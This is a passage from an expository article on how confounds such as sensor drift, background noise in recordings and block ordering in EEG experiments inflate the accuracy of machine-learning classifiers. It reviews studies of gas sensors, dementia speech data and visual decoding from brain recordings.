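| Three gases | Yes | Slightly above chance | Slightly above 60% | 33.3% |

Only the three gases with the correction gave the result expected from a sound experiment, with accuracy near chance in clean air and higher after the release. Without the correction, the classifier identified the gas almost equally well before and after its release.

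In the ten-gas test, the corrected accuracy of about 80% at 35 seconds, just before the jump to nearly 100%, is harder to interpret. Dennler and colleagues assume that the gas reached the sensors between 30 and 40 seconds. Air moving at the tunnel's 0.21 metres per second would cross its whole length in about 12 seconds, so gas released at 20 seconds had probably reached the sensors by 35 seconds. The gas may therefore have contributed to the 80% accuracy, but it cannot explain the above-chance accuracy before the release.

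### Which results are in doubt

By the end of 2021, other publications had cited the dataset more than 100 times. Dennler and colleagues found 18 that had used it to test gas classification. None of them described subtracting the baseline, and at least one reported 100% accuracy. Four described normalising the data, which removes differences of scale but may not remove the drift.

Dennler and colleagues conclude that many of these studies, and possibly all, overestimated their accuracy. They did not rerun the 18 analyses, because the teams had used different parts of the data and few had released their code, so the size of the overestimates is unknown. The 60% figure can't be used to estimate it, because that figure comes from fewer sensors on a board slightly to the side of the gas plume. A grouped split would not recover the true accuracy either, because if all the recordings of a gas come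 from one batch, holding out that batch leaves none of the gas for training.

The damage also depends on each study's aim. Several of the 18 present general methods for compressing or clustering large tables of numbers and use the gas data as an example. Studies that estimate the distance to a gas source from fluctuations in its concentration are largely unaffected, because they do not try to identify the gas.

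One of the 18 led to a public dispute. In 2020 Nabil Imam and Thomas Cleland published a program, modelled on the part of the brain that processes smell, that learned ten gases from one sample each and then recognised copies of those samples in which noise had replaced many of the values. Four years later, in *Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit*, Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker reran the program with samples taken 15 seconds into each recording, before the gas was released. It recognised toluene just as well. When they trained it on one recording of a gas and tested it on another recording of the same gas, it failed.

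In their reply to that criticism, Moyal, Imam and Cleland (2024) accepted that drift in these data was at least as large as the differences between gases. They argued that this did not matter because they had used single samples and tested only whether the program could restore a pattern it had stored. They attributed the failure on new recordings to the plume, which carries a different concentration to each sensor every time.

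Their defence holds for pattern restoration, because any ten distinct patterns would have worked. But for the same reason, the experiment is not evidence that the program recognises smells. Taking one sample per gas does not remove the drift either, because each sample still reflects the state of the sensors on the day it was recorded.

Chang, Byun and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Drift Effect in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor*, repeated the main analysis with several deep-learning methods and compared sensor locations as well as times. They too found that the recordings could be separated by gas before any gas was released, and concluded that the drift inflates accuracy. Two of them appear to have written one of the 18 publications in doubt. Their results confirm that the problem isn't limited to one kind of classifier, but could not show how common such batches are in other collections.

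*A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation* still recommends the wind-tunnel data as an ideal testbed for methods that remove drift. It mentions the criticisms by Dennler and Chang, but applies them to a different dataset, from 16 sensors, and describes them as concerning gas concentrations. The recommendation could badly mislead developers because drift helps to identify the gas in the wind-tunnel data, so a method that removed it perfectly might score lower than one that left it alone.

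### The same order every day

A newer dataset avoids recording each gas in its own month. *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays* (Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch, 2025) presents 700 recordings made on 39 days over 12 months, using a commercial electronic nose with 62 sensors. The five samples were dilute ethanol and two concentrations each of diacetyl, which smells of butter, and 2-phenylethanol, which smells of roses. All five were measured on each of the 39 days, so the date cannot identify the sample, and a grouped split by day leaves every class in both the training and test sets.

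However, they kept the same order every day. Three measurements of ethanol came first, then three each of weak diacetyl, strong diacetyl, ethanol again, weak 2-phenylethanol and strong 2-phenylethanol. This suited their aim of measuring slow drift, since any effect of the order would be much the same in January and in June. For a classifier, though, the fixed order ties the class to the time of day. Weak diacetyl always follows ethanol, and strong 2-phenylethanol always comes last, after about five hours of 20-minute measurements.

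The effect should be much smaller than in the wind tunnel. Wörner and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each sensor's baseline as a percentage of its mean. It was 26% to 41% over the whole period, but only 0.4% to 1.2% within a single day. They also flushed the sensors with clean air for 24 hours before each measurement day and let the temperature settle for about 90 minutes.

A small change can still help a classifier if it is consistent, and a split by day would not expose this, because the samples were measured in the same order on the training days and the test days. Ethanol is the only sample with two places in the daily order, so one could check directly by leaving the later ethanol measurements out of the training data and testing the classifier on them. If it misclassified many of them as the samples measured just before or after, it would probably be relying on the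 order. Dennler's test would also work, because every recording begins with clean air. Wörner and colleagues report neither check.

### When humidity is evidence

Measuring the classes in random order, a remedy covered in a later section, breaks the link between class and time, but it does not settle how to handle conditions that the sample itself may change. In *Isolating the Contributions of Resistance-Ratio Normalization and Humidity Fusion*, Nambi, Bhimireddy and McElroy (2026) built an electronic nose from three metal oxide sensors, with parts costing $83, and tested it on the vapour above nine liquids. They measured each liquid 50 times, interleaving the liquids at random.

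A random forest using only the three gas sensors identified the liquid in 90.2% of trials. Almost all its mistakes were between water and glycerol. In a typical run of 450 trials, it mistook water for glycerol 23 times and glycerol for water 22 times, and made one other error. Glycerol hardly evaporates at room temperature, so the sensors probably received little from it except water vapour.

The device also had a humidity sensor, but Nambi and colleagues had not yet given its readings to the classifier. The average relative humidity was 57.2% for water, 48.5% for glycerol and about 45% for the other seven liquids. When they added humidity as a fourth input, accuracy rose to 99.3%. In a stricter test, they trained the classifier on one day's samples and tested it on samples prepared separately and measured on another day. Adding humidity helped less in this test, raising accuracy from 86.7%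 to 93.3%, or six more correct answers in 90 trials.

Whether humidity is a confound here, as wet ground and the date were in earlier cases, depends on where the moisture came from. Moisture that evaporated from the liquid in the dish is part of the target signal, as ethanol vapour is when the dish holds ethanol, while moisture already in the room is a recording condition. The humidity sensor measures both together.

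Several results suggest that the humidity signal came from the dish. A classifier using humidity alone recognised water very well and glycerol fairly well, but was close to chance on the other seven liquids. Humidity did not rise or fall steadily over the trials of any liquid. Adding temperature or estimated carbon dioxide instead of humidity barely helped, so the gain from humidity did not come simply from having a fourth input.

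The results for two of the other liquids are harder to explain. The ammonia and hydrogen peroxide solutions were mostly water, yet the air above them was no more humid than the air above pure solvents. Nambi and colleagues suggest that a minute of exposure may have been too short for the humidity to build up, or that the dissolved substances limited how much water evaporated. The first suggestion is unconvincing by itself, because distilled water was exposed for the same length of time. All the trials of each liquid also came from just two preparations, and interleaving the trials does not protect against differences in how the liquids were prepared or stored.

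Storage matters most for glycerol, which absorbs water from the air. Its humidity readings ranged from 41.4% to 56.5%, far more widely than those of the seven other liquids that the classifier identified easily. The glycerol may have absorbed some moisture from the room before the experiment, in which case the humidity above the dish would depend on the weather and how long the bottle had been open. The evidence that humidity is part of the target signal is therefore good for water but weaker for glycerol.

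Even moisture that does come from the dish can mislead a classifier that uses total humidity. If the room became nine percentage points more humid and the readings shifted by the same amount, the average for glycerol would be 57.5%, almost exactly the earlier average for water, and a classifier trained on the old values would confuse the two again. The rise in humidity after the sample enters the chamber would be a safer input than the humidity level. Each trial began with 30 seconds without the sample, so Nambi and colleagues could have measured this rise, but they recorded only the average humidity during exposure. Humidity from those first 30 seconds would also allow a target-removed test of whether the room or the previous trial was helping the classifier identify the sample.

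A condition that the target does not cause can still be useful evidence if the two stay linked wherever the classifier is used. Rain, for example, may predict fewer motorcycles across Germany, but not in a place where people ride in all weathers. In the wind-tunnel data, toluene was linked to June 2011 only because someone had scheduled its recordings for that month, so there is no reason to expect the link to hold elsewhere.

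Humidity can also improve accuracy without being evidence about the sample. Water vapour changes the resistance of a metal oxide film, so a classifier may need the humidity to interpret its other readings. In that case, humidity alone would not identify the sample. In Nambi's results, however, humidity alone could distinguish water from glycerol, so the classifier probably used it as direct evidence.

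A drop in accuracy after baseline correction does not always mean that the correction removed a shortcut. In a second set of 245 trials, Nambi and colleagues divided each sensor's resistance by its value in clean air just before the exposure. Accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points for the random forest and by 8 to 9 points for two simpler classifiers. Nambi and colleagues attribute the drop to sensors that had not fully recovered when the baseline was measured, so dividing by it added noise. The correction probably did not remove a drift shortcut like the one in the wind-tunnel case, because the liquids were in random order and drift was unlikely to correlate with the class.

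Nambi and colleagues were more suspicious of another result. The device's estimate of total organic vapour identified all nine liquids without error. They could not explain why it worked so well, and left it out of every analysis. It may have been a genuine signal, since it was highest for the three volatile solvents and lowest for water and glycerol, as a measure of organic vapour should be. But the chip calculates the estimate by an undocumented method, relative to an internal clean-air baseline that they had not logged.

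## Dementia detected from the silent parts of speech recordings

In the collection that most research on detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech uses, a neural network identified patients slightly more accurately from the silences than from the whole recordings. A classifier that detects the disease from a person's voice should have little information to use while nobody is talking. Pauses can therefore serve the same purpose as the clean air recorded before each gas release, when there was no target signal.

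### The Pitt corpus

The Pitt corpus is a set of interviews from the 1980s, now available through the DementiaBank archive. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the corpus includes 104 older people without dementia, 208 with probable or possible Alzheimer's disease and 85 with an unknown diagnosis. All of them described "Cookie Theft", a drawing of children stealing from a cookie jar that is part of a standard test of language disorders. An interviewer prompted them, so most recordings contain two voices.

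No published account seems to explain why the recordings of patients and controls sound different. Gauder and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer’s Speech Datasets*, suggest that the original team took little care over acoustics because it did not plan to analyze the recordings automatically. They list varying noise, microphone movements and extra voices among the problems.

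The file format may reveal the diagnosis in a few recordings. In *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) found seven picture descriptions with 8,000 samples per second instead of the usual 44,100, all from people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment. In a subset of the corpus, Gauder and colleagues found 16 MP3 files with a constant bit rate, meaning every second of sound takes up the same amount of data, and all 16 came from controls. The interviews are older than the MP3 format, so some differences between the groups may have arisen when the recordings were digitised. But these files are too few to explain the near-perfect accuracy that Liu and colleagues found.

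### What the acoustic features contain

Many speech classifiers use mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. To compute them, a program starts from a spectrogram with frequency bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them, takes logarithms, and condenses each window of about 20 milliseconds into a dozen or two numbers that describe the shape of the spectrum. That shape depends on the position of the tongue and lips, but also on the room and the microphone. At frequency *f*, the recorded energy is approximately

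*Y*(*f*) = *H*(*f*) *S*(*f*) + *N*(*f*)

where *S* is the voice, *H* is the effect of the room and microphone on it, and *N* is the background noise. In a pause *S* is zero and only the noise remains. During loud speech the noise matters little, and the logarithm turns the product into log *H* + log *S*, so a microphone that weakens high frequencies shifts every window by the same amount. Subtracting each coefficient's average over the recording removes a constant shift, but not the noise between words.

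The other common input comes from wav2vec 2.0, a neural network that learns from large amounts of unlabelled speech. Its basic version turns every 20 milliseconds of sound into 768 numbers, called an embedding. The network is not trained to ignore the room, and embeddings of this kind contain information about it. In *Beyond Decodability*, Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026) tested a similar network, HuBERT, and found that a linear formula applied to its embeddings accounted for about 80% of the variation in measured background noise between recordings.

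### Near-perfect accuracy from silence

Liu and colleagues used the time stamps in the corpus's manual transcripts to split each recording into the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and silence, and joined the silent stretches into one clip. They then fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 (continued its training) with the diagnoses as labels, on up to 35 seconds of each recording or clip. They kept one recording per participant, so nobody appeared in both the training and test sets.

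For comparison, the researchers used Mandarin recordings of the same picture task from a Shanghai hospital and two subsets of the Pitt corpus called ADReSS and ADReSSo. The organisers of two research competitions made these subsets by balancing the groups for age and sex, reducing the noise and evening out the volume.

| Recordings | Whole recording | Participant's speech | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
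| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 90.3% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, noise reduced and volume normalised | 82.0% | 77.4% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin, original | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | Not tested | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | Not tested | 61.3% |

The 98.9% corresponds to about three mistakes in 260 clips. A simpler classifier using 6,373 standard acoustic measurements of the silence reached 87.6%, so the result did not depend on wav2vec 2.0 alone. On the Mandarin silences, the same measurements gave 49% to 56%.

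Liu and colleagues used data from 168 patients and 99 controls in the Pitt corpus, so always answering "Alzheimer's" would be right about 63% of the time. The 63.1% accuracy on silence after noise reduction is therefore probably no better than guessing. For the same reason, 82% on the processed Pitt recordings is weaker than 80.7% on ADReSS, where the groups are equal in size and guessing gives 50%.

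In another test, Liu and colleagues trained the network only on participants' speech and tested it on the interviewer's. It still identified the participant's diagnosis 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Mandarin interviews. The interviewer and the participant shared a room and a microphone, which would explain the result.

Interviewers may also have behaved differently with patients. *MindBridge* (2026) reports that in 109 of the original Pitt recordings, interviewers spoke for a median of 5.9 seconds with impaired participants and 2.1 seconds with controls. However, a network trained only on participants' voices could not have learned that extra prompting goes with dementia. More seriously, Liu and colleagues do not make clear whether the interviewer clips came from the same recordings as the training speech. If they did, the network could have recognised individual recordings.

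Noise reduction lowered the accuracy on silence to about the level of guessing, but this does not prove that it removed the confound from the speech. The program that Liu and colleagues used sets a threshold for each frequency band and suppresses any sound below it. In a pause, nearly everything falls below the threshold, so little remains to classify. While someone talks, the voice lifts many bands above the threshold, and the noise in those bands passes through with it. Echo and the microphone's effect on the voice also remain. A target-removed test on the processed silences would miss all three.

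### Weaker traces in ADReSSo

Gauder and colleagues applied the target-removed test to the ADReSSo training data, which contain one recording from each of 77 controls and 81 patients. A speech detector marked the stretches without speech. The researchers computed MFCCs or wav2vec 2.0 embeddings from those stretches alone and passed them to a small neural network. They ran wav2vec 2.0 on each stretch separately because it mixes in information from neighbouring sound, so the embeddings of silence could otherwise have contained traces of speech.

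The average AUROC on non-speech reached 0.66, well below what Liu and colleagues' near-perfect accuracy would imply but clearly above chance (0.5). Neither the competition organisers' noise reduction nor two methods that Gauder and colleagues tried consistently lowered the score, and one of them raised it for the embeddings. That method may have made the differences between recordings clearer, or the speech detector may have left some faint speech in the segments treated as silence.

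The constant-bit-rate files could explain part of the 0.66. A classifier that recognised those 16 controls and guessed on everyone else would have an AUROC of about 0.60. But the clearest sign of the bit rate was between 14 and 16 kHz, and Gauder and colleagues had resampled the sound to 16,000 samples per second, which removes everything above 8 kHz. The explanation therefore works only if the files also differed below 8 kHz. This is plausible, because Gauder and colleagues found different levels of background noise in the two kinds of file.

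Gauder and colleagues found a stronger effect in recordings of Spanish speakers from a clinic in Chile. Annotators had marked speech by hand, counting coughs, laughs and filled pauses such as "um" as speech, and the AUROC on the remaining audio still reached 0.75. Sixteen of the 21 patients' recordings had a low sampling rate, compared with two of the 18 controls'. Ten of the controls' recordings used a compression format found in none of the patients'. They reduced every recording to the lowest sampling rate, but the class remained detectable, presumably because the devices differed in other ways. Evening out the loudness before reducing noise brought the score closer to chance.

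### Pauses as a symptom

A classifier could score well on silence without using a shortcut if it measured how long people paused. Pausing is a plausible symptom, since people who struggle to find a word or remember a story stop more often or for longer. *Automated pause analysis of connected speech from story recall* (Hale, He and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 people with mild cognitive impairment and 25 unimpaired people matched for age, sex, race and education. After noise reduction, the impaired group still had longer pauses when retelling a story, and people with longer pauses tended to have lower memory scores.

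A classifier can also use the timing of speech without receiving audio. In *Pauses for Detection of Alzheimer's Disease*, Yuan, Cai and colleagues (2021) marked pauses in transcripts and trained language models on the text. The models reached 89.6% accuracy on the ADReSS test set. Background noise could not have contributed directly to this result, but the models also used the words, so the figure does not measure the value of pauses alone.

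Liu and colleagues joined the silences into one clip, which removed most of the timing information because the network could no longer distinguish one long pause from several short ones. The network may still have been able to use the total amount of silence. The average picture description in the corpus lasts only 70 seconds, so many participants probably paused for less than 35 seconds in total, which would have made their clips shorter than that.

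Noise reduction separates the two explanations better because it changes how a pause sounds but not how long it lasts. If the network had relied on the length of the clips, its accuracy should have stayed high after noise reduction, but it fell from 98.9% to about chance. Audible breathing is harder to exclude, since joining the clips preserves it and noise reduction may remove it. But patients in Shanghai presumably breathe audibly too, and the silences in their recordings were nearly useless for detecting dementia.

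A direct comparison also suggests that timing is a weak cue in this corpus. Gholijani Farahani and Bastanfard (2026), in *Transcript-Free Lightweight Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Spontaneous Speech*, trained classifiers on 176 Pitt recordings, with splits grouped by speaker. Patients paused for longer on average, but 13 measurements of pause timing gave an average AUROC of 0.43, which is below chance. MFCC measurements gave 0.65. Both scores are far lower than Liu and colleagues' results would suggest for the original recordings, so the study may have used the denoised versions, which DementiaBank also distributes.

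In fake-speech detection, the length of the silence is itself the confound. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) examined ASVspoof, a standard dataset for telling real speech from synthetic or altered speech, and found that the real recordings tended to have longer silences at the beginning and end. A model given only the length of the opening silence reached up to 85% accuracy. Trimming the silences raised an established detector's error rate from 3.6% to 15.5%. Joining silences into one clip, as Liu and colleagues did, would have hidden much of this confound, so the right control depends on which property of the silence is the suspected confound.

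### Newer dementia studies

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 address the problem but don't agree on a remedy. In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) found evidence against noise reduction. They trained classifiers on the original Pitt recordings or on processed versions and tested them on the Lu corpus, a separate set of 56 Cookie Theft recordings. Training on the original recordings gave the best result, a macro-F1 of 0.745. Each of the five noise-reduction programs made the results worse, even when applied to both the training and test recordings.

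This result counts against the view that classifiers trained on the original recordings mainly learn to recognise background noise, because such a classifier should have failed on Lu. The findings may differ because Sun and colleagues left the pre-trained speech network unchanged and trained only the layers added to it, whereas Liu and colleagues adapted the network itself. Sun and colleagues also found similar scores for the original and denoised Pitt recordings when they trained and tested within that collection, so their classifier probably relied less on the noise. With 56 test recordings, each mistake changes accuracy by almost two percentage points, so small differences between methods mean little.

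Kopar and colleagues tested whether sound conditions still affect the diagnosis when speech is present. They added noise or echo to ADReSSo recordings and counted how often a trained classifier's output changed. In the most extreme case, noise changed 51% of the diagnoses and echo changed 8%. Noise had this effect even though its measured level did not differ significantly between patients and controls in the original recordings.

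The experiment shows that the classifier is sensitive to noise, but not that it uses noise as a shortcut. At the heaviest setting, the noise was as loud as the recording, and even a classifier that relied only on speech would make mistakes when it could no longer detect the speech clearly. About half of the answers changed, which one would also expect if the noise pushed every recording towards the same diagnosis.

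In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) applied the silence test to five other clinical speech collections, and they recommend it as a routine check. In TORGO, a collection for dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control, classifiers given only silence reached a weighted F1 of up to 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the best score on unprocessed whole recordings. But TORGO has only 15 speakers, so testing on a fifth of them means testing on three people. For depression, classifiers given only silence scored between 0.66 and 0.74. Always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66, because about three-quarters of the participants were not depressed.

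Before their analysis, Zhao and colleagues excluded the seven Pitt recordings with the low sampling rate and cut out the speech of the interviewer, who prompts impaired speakers more often. These steps remove two confounds but leave the background noise that accompanies the participant's voice.

Gauder and colleagues recommend using transcripts when recording conditions vary, but transcripts can have confounds too. In PROCESS-2, a newer collection of remote assessments, Zhao and colleagues found two styles of transcript, one that marked pauses and fillers and one in plain prose. About half of the healthy participants had plain transcripts, compared with a quarter of those with dementia. Transcript style alone distinguished the two groups with an unweighted average recall of about 63%. Zhao and colleagues removed the extra markings and checked their results separately for each style.

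Newer collections are designed to prevent the problem during recording. For *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026), a German project, every site recorded in a quiet room with the same iPad model and app. *Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment* (2025) uses recordings from a Nuremberg memory clinic, where the impaired and unimpaired participants came from the same patient pool, which makes it less likely that the two groups went through different procedures.

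Even a standardised collection needs checking. The Neurovoz team reports that it recorded everyone in its Spanish Parkinson's disease collection in the same environment with the same equipment. Jouaiti and Ma still obtained F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.71 when they used the silences to classify nearly equal numbers of patients and controls. Their automatic detector may have left some speech in the clips, so listening to them would be a sensible next step.

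## EEG classifiers and the order of stimuli

The order in which an experimenter shows pictures can be enough to create a confound, even in a laboratory experiment on vision where each volunteer wears the same electrodes and looks at the same screen throughout. Such an experiment is far more controlled than the Pitt interviews, whose acoustics were largely accidental.

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages between electrodes on the scalp. When a volunteer sees a picture, these voltages change for a few hundred milliseconds. They also drift slowly for reasons unrelated to the picture, such as changes in the skin's electrical potential, much as a gas sensor's baseline does. EEG segments recorded a few seconds apart therefore tend to be more alike than segments recorded ten minutes apart, whatever the volunteer was looking at.

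In a block design, the experimenter shows all the pictures of one class together, for example fifty pandas and then fifty pianos. In a randomised design, pandas and pianos come in mixed order. If each class has only one block, each class is recorded during a different period, and a classifier can use the drift in the EEG signal over time to tell the classes apart.

### Forty classes from brain recordings

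Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification*, tried to identify from EEG what a person was looking at. Six volunteers viewed 2,000 ImageNet photographs, fifty from each of forty classes, for half a second each. All fifty photographs of a class came in a row, which took 25 seconds, and then the screen went black for ten seconds before the next class. The volunteers saw ten classes in each of four sessions and rested between sessions.

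The team trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a signal one time step at a time, on voltages from 128 electrodes. The network named the correct class for 82.9% of the test recordings. Guessing would give 2.5%, and the best earlier result they cited was 29%, with only twelve classes. An earlier version of the paper, which Spampinato and colleagues posted in 2016, had reported about 40% with seven volunteers and a 32-channel cap.

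The team split the data by photograph, with 80% for training, 10% for choosing between network designs and 10% for testing. No photograph appeared in more than one part, so the network could not succeed by remembering individual photographs. But all three parts contained recordings from every block. If they chose the test photographs at random, nearly every one came immediately before or after a training photograph of the same class.

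### Classifying the time of recording

Li, Johansen and colleagues argued in *Training on the test set?* (2018) that the network had learned to recognise the block rather than the picture. They later extended their experiments from one volunteer to six in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*.

Li and colleagues began with the original data, on which the original team's code reached 93.7% accuracy. When they cut each recording down to a single millisecond, taken from a random moment while the photograph was on the screen, the same network still reached 92.9%. The brain's response to a picture unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds, so a random millisecond falls at a different stage of it each time. A voltage level that stays nearly constant for the whole block explains the result much better than the brain's response does.

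The 2017 paper describes a filter that keeps only frequencies between 14 and 71 Hz, which would have removed such a level. Spampinato's team told Li and colleagues by email that this was a misprint and that they had not applied the filter. When Li and colleagues removed everything below 14 Hz themselves, accuracy fell from about 93% to 32.4%. That is still thirteen times chance, and we cannot tell from filtering alone whether the remaining accuracy came from the pictures.

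They next trained on five of the volunteers and tested on the sixth, so no block appeared in both the training and test sets. Accuracy fell to about 3%. This grouped split removes the shortcut, but the classifier must also work on a new brain, with the electrodes in slightly different places. Even a classifier that had learned real responses to pictures might therefore fail.

New recordings gave stronger evidence. Li and colleagues showed a volunteer the same 2,000 photographs twice, once in the original blocks and once in random order. Without the filter, a support vector machine identified the class 100% of the time in the block design and 2.7% in random order. None of the five kinds of classifier they tried did better than chance on the randomised recordings, with or without the filter.

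The randomised session also consisted of forty 25-second blocks, but each block contained a mixture of classes. In their most telling experiment, Li and colleagues gave each block its own arbitrary label, applied it to all fifty photographs in the block, and trained classifiers to predict it. The label contains almost no information about what is in a photograph, so a classifier that responds to the pictures should fail. The support vector machine again reached 100% accuracy, and a convolutional network reached 47.7% even with the 14–71 Hz filter in place.

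The same thing happened when the volunteer watched four-second film clips of twelve activities, where guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. On filtered recordings, the convolutional network identified the activity in a block design 65.9% of the time and arbitrary block labels 72.9% of the time.

Li and colleagues also trained classifiers on one block-design recording and tested them on another from the same person. When the classes appeared in the same order in both recordings, accuracy on unfiltered data fell steeply but stayed above chance, and accuracy on filtered data fell to chance. For one volunteer, they made a third recording with the classes in a different order. Accuracy between recordings with different orders was at chance even on unfiltered data.

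This last comparison is valuable because only the order changes, while the person, the classes and the block design stay the same. It also shows that a grouped split by session is not enough when every session follows the same order, because some of the drift repeats between sessions and the time since the start remains a usable cue. The same might be true of the odour dataset, which has a fixed daily order. However, the evidence for the different order comes from a single volunteer.

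### The case for a correct block design

Most of the original team replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), by Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues. They accept that slow drift inflated the 82.9% accuracy, because they had inadvertently used unfiltered data. They deny that drift explains most of the accuracy that remains after proper filtering, and they attribute the size of the effect in Li's recordings to how Li's team made them.

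Palazzo and colleagues first repeated the original analysis on filtered EEG signals. The LSTM now reached at most 21.8% accuracy. Their newer network, EEG-ChannelNet, reached 48.8% using only activity between 55 and 95 Hz. They argue that activity this fast cannot carry a slow drift, and that other research links these frequencies to attention and visual processing.

The first part of that argument is weaker than it looks, because a filter that removes slow changes in the voltage still keeps slow changes in the strength of fast activity. If a volunteer's jaw or forehead tenses during one block and relaxes in the next, the muscles add more fast activity to the first block, and the filter lets it through. Li's convolutional network could still recognise arbitrary blocks after a 14–71 Hz filter, so some cue of this kind survived in those recordings. It is unknown whether one also survived between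 55 and 95 Hz in the original recordings.

Palazzo and colleagues then ran a target-removed test, applying networks trained on EEG recorded during the photographs to the ten seconds of black screen between classes. They counted an answer as correct if it was the class shown just before or just after. Four networks scored between 3.8% and 9.1%, compared with 5% for guessing, and the team considers the contribution from drift negligible.

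A low score here is weaker evidence against a confound than a high score would have been for one. The networks may have failed because they had not been trained on EEG from a black screen, which differs from EEG during a rapid series of photographs. In the wind-tunnel study, by contrast, Dennler and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the clean air. The equivalent here would be to train on some segments of each black screen and test on other segments of the same one.

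The timing also makes a low score on the black screen more likely. Palazzo and colleagues expect correlations in EEG to have little effect because they seem to last a few seconds, not minutes. But a test photograph usually had a training photograph of the same class half a second away, whereas a moment of black screen was on average about two and a half seconds from the nearest block. A correlation that faded within two seconds would help the classifier a great deal with the photographs and hardly at all with the black screen.

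### Long sessions and tired volunteers

Their objections to Li's recordings are more persuasive. Spampinato's volunteers worked for about four minutes at a time, with rests. Li's volunteers viewed photographs for more than 23 minutes with no reported break, and file times suggest that one spent over three hours on the whole series. Attention to a dull task declines within about eight minutes. If the volunteers stopped attending to the pictures, the recordings would contain less of the target signal and proportionally more drift.

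Palazzo and colleagues also object to the randomised sequence. The brain is still processing one photograph when the next appears half a second later, so responses to different classes overlap. When images are shown in blocks by class, the overlapping responses belong to the same class. People also notice when they see fifty dogs in a row, and they tend to respond faster and more consistently when the category stays the same. Chance accuracy in Li's randomised recordings could therefore mean that the design suppressed the signal the classifiers needed.

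To measure the effect under better conditions, the team recorded six volunteers as each viewed 1,000 photographs in random order, in a single session of about eleven and a half minutes. With the true classes as labels, their networks scored at chance, 2.1% to 3.0%. With arbitrary block labels and data pooled from all six people, four networks scored 5.1% to 11.4%. The team then tried their own version of Li's convolutional network, with a filter like Li's and a separate model for each person. The table compares the two teams' results for that network. Palazzo and colleagues calculated Li's averages over six volunteers from Li's published figures.

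| Recording and labels | Li and colleagues | Palazzo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Block design, true classes | 53.4% | 33.5% |
| Random order, arbitrary block labels | 53.3% | 19.6% |

In Li's data, the network was as accurate with meaningless labels as with real classes. In Palazzo's data, accuracy was 14 percentage points higher with the real classes, and the gap grew to 25 points (40.5% against 15.8%) with EEG-ChannelNet and pooled data. Palazzo and colleagues treat this gap as evidence that the EEG signals contain genuine visual information.

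The two rows are not a fair comparison for that purpose. The block-design recordings contained twice as many photographs per person, which gives a network more to learn from. They were also split into four sessions of ten classes each, with rests between sessions to keep the volunteers alert. This tied each class to a session as well as to a block, so a network that recognised only the session would raise its accuracy from 2.5% to 10%. The randomised recording had no such sessions. However, the 19.6% may overstate the drift, because 1,000 photographs in blocks of fifty make only 20 blocks. If each block had one label, guessing would give 5% rather than the 2.5% that Palazzo and colleagues assume.

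The averages for Li's volunteers also hide large individual differences. For four of the six, accuracy was higher with arbitrary labels than with real classes. Accuracy with arbitrary labels was 84.1% for one volunteer but only 19.2% for another, compared with 48.1% for the latter's real classes. The strength of the confound evidently varies considerably between people, even in the same laboratory with the same long sessions.

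Palazzo and colleagues tabulate the effect of drift against session length. Accuracy exceeds chance by 4.4 percentage points for the four-minute sessions, 17.1 for the eleven-minute one, 50.3 for Li's 23 minutes and 61.9 for the 28 minutes of film clips. The trend is plausible, since longer sessions leave more time for drift and boredom, but session length is not all that changes along the series. The first figure comes from the black-screen test and the others from arbitrary labels, and the last two come from a different laboratory with different equipment.

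The second explanation from Palazzo's team is that Li's team trained a separate model for each person. Drift differs between people, so it should be less useful to a model trained on everyone's data. Palazzo's own results show this for Li's network but not for EEG-ChannelNet. Palazzo's team deliberately filtered its data in the wrong direction to create a strong artificial correlation in time. Pooling everyone's data then reduced the accuracy of Li's network on the block design from 66.8% to 8.7%, but raised that of EEG-ChannelNet, which had produced the team's best filtered result, from 80.3% to 91.6%. The original 82.9%, which both teams regard as inflated, also came from pooled data.

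### What the two teams' data settle

Both teams now agree that the 82.9% was too high and that unfiltered drift was a cause. Both found that accuracy was at chance when they showed the photographs in random order and used the true classes. Both also found that a network can identify an arbitrary block better than chance, though the effect was much larger in Li's recordings, probably partly because of long sessions.

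We don't know how much of the 48.8% reflects what the volunteers saw. Further analysis of the original recordings is unlikely to tell us, because each volunteer saw each class in only one block. A network could distinguish the dog block from the piano block by the response to dogs, by the state of the electrodes or by how sleepy the volunteer was, and there is no second dog block from the same volunteer to check against.

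A new experiment could answer this question while keeping the advantages of blocks. Each volunteer would see every class in several short blocks, with rests between sessions and a new class order in each session. Researchers would then train the classifier on some sessions and test it on the others. Li ran a similar test on one volunteer with two class orders, and accuracy was at chance, but the sessions were long, so Palazzo's objection about attention could still apply. Until someone repeats the test with short sessions, anyone who reads the 48.8% as visual decoding bears the burden of proof, because the shortcut was available and the 2017 network was shown to benefit from it.

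The teams also disagreed about the second half of the 2017 paper. Spampinato and colleagues had trained an image network to reproduce the EEG features of each photograph, then classified photographs by those features. Li and colleagues replaced the EEG features with random numbers that were similar within a class and different between classes. On a separate set of photographs, the resulting classifier scored 95.9%, against 94.9% for the image network's unmodified output. Palazzo and colleagues replied that the random numbers worked because Li's team had built the classes into them, whereas the EEG network had to learn from brain signals how to separate the classes.

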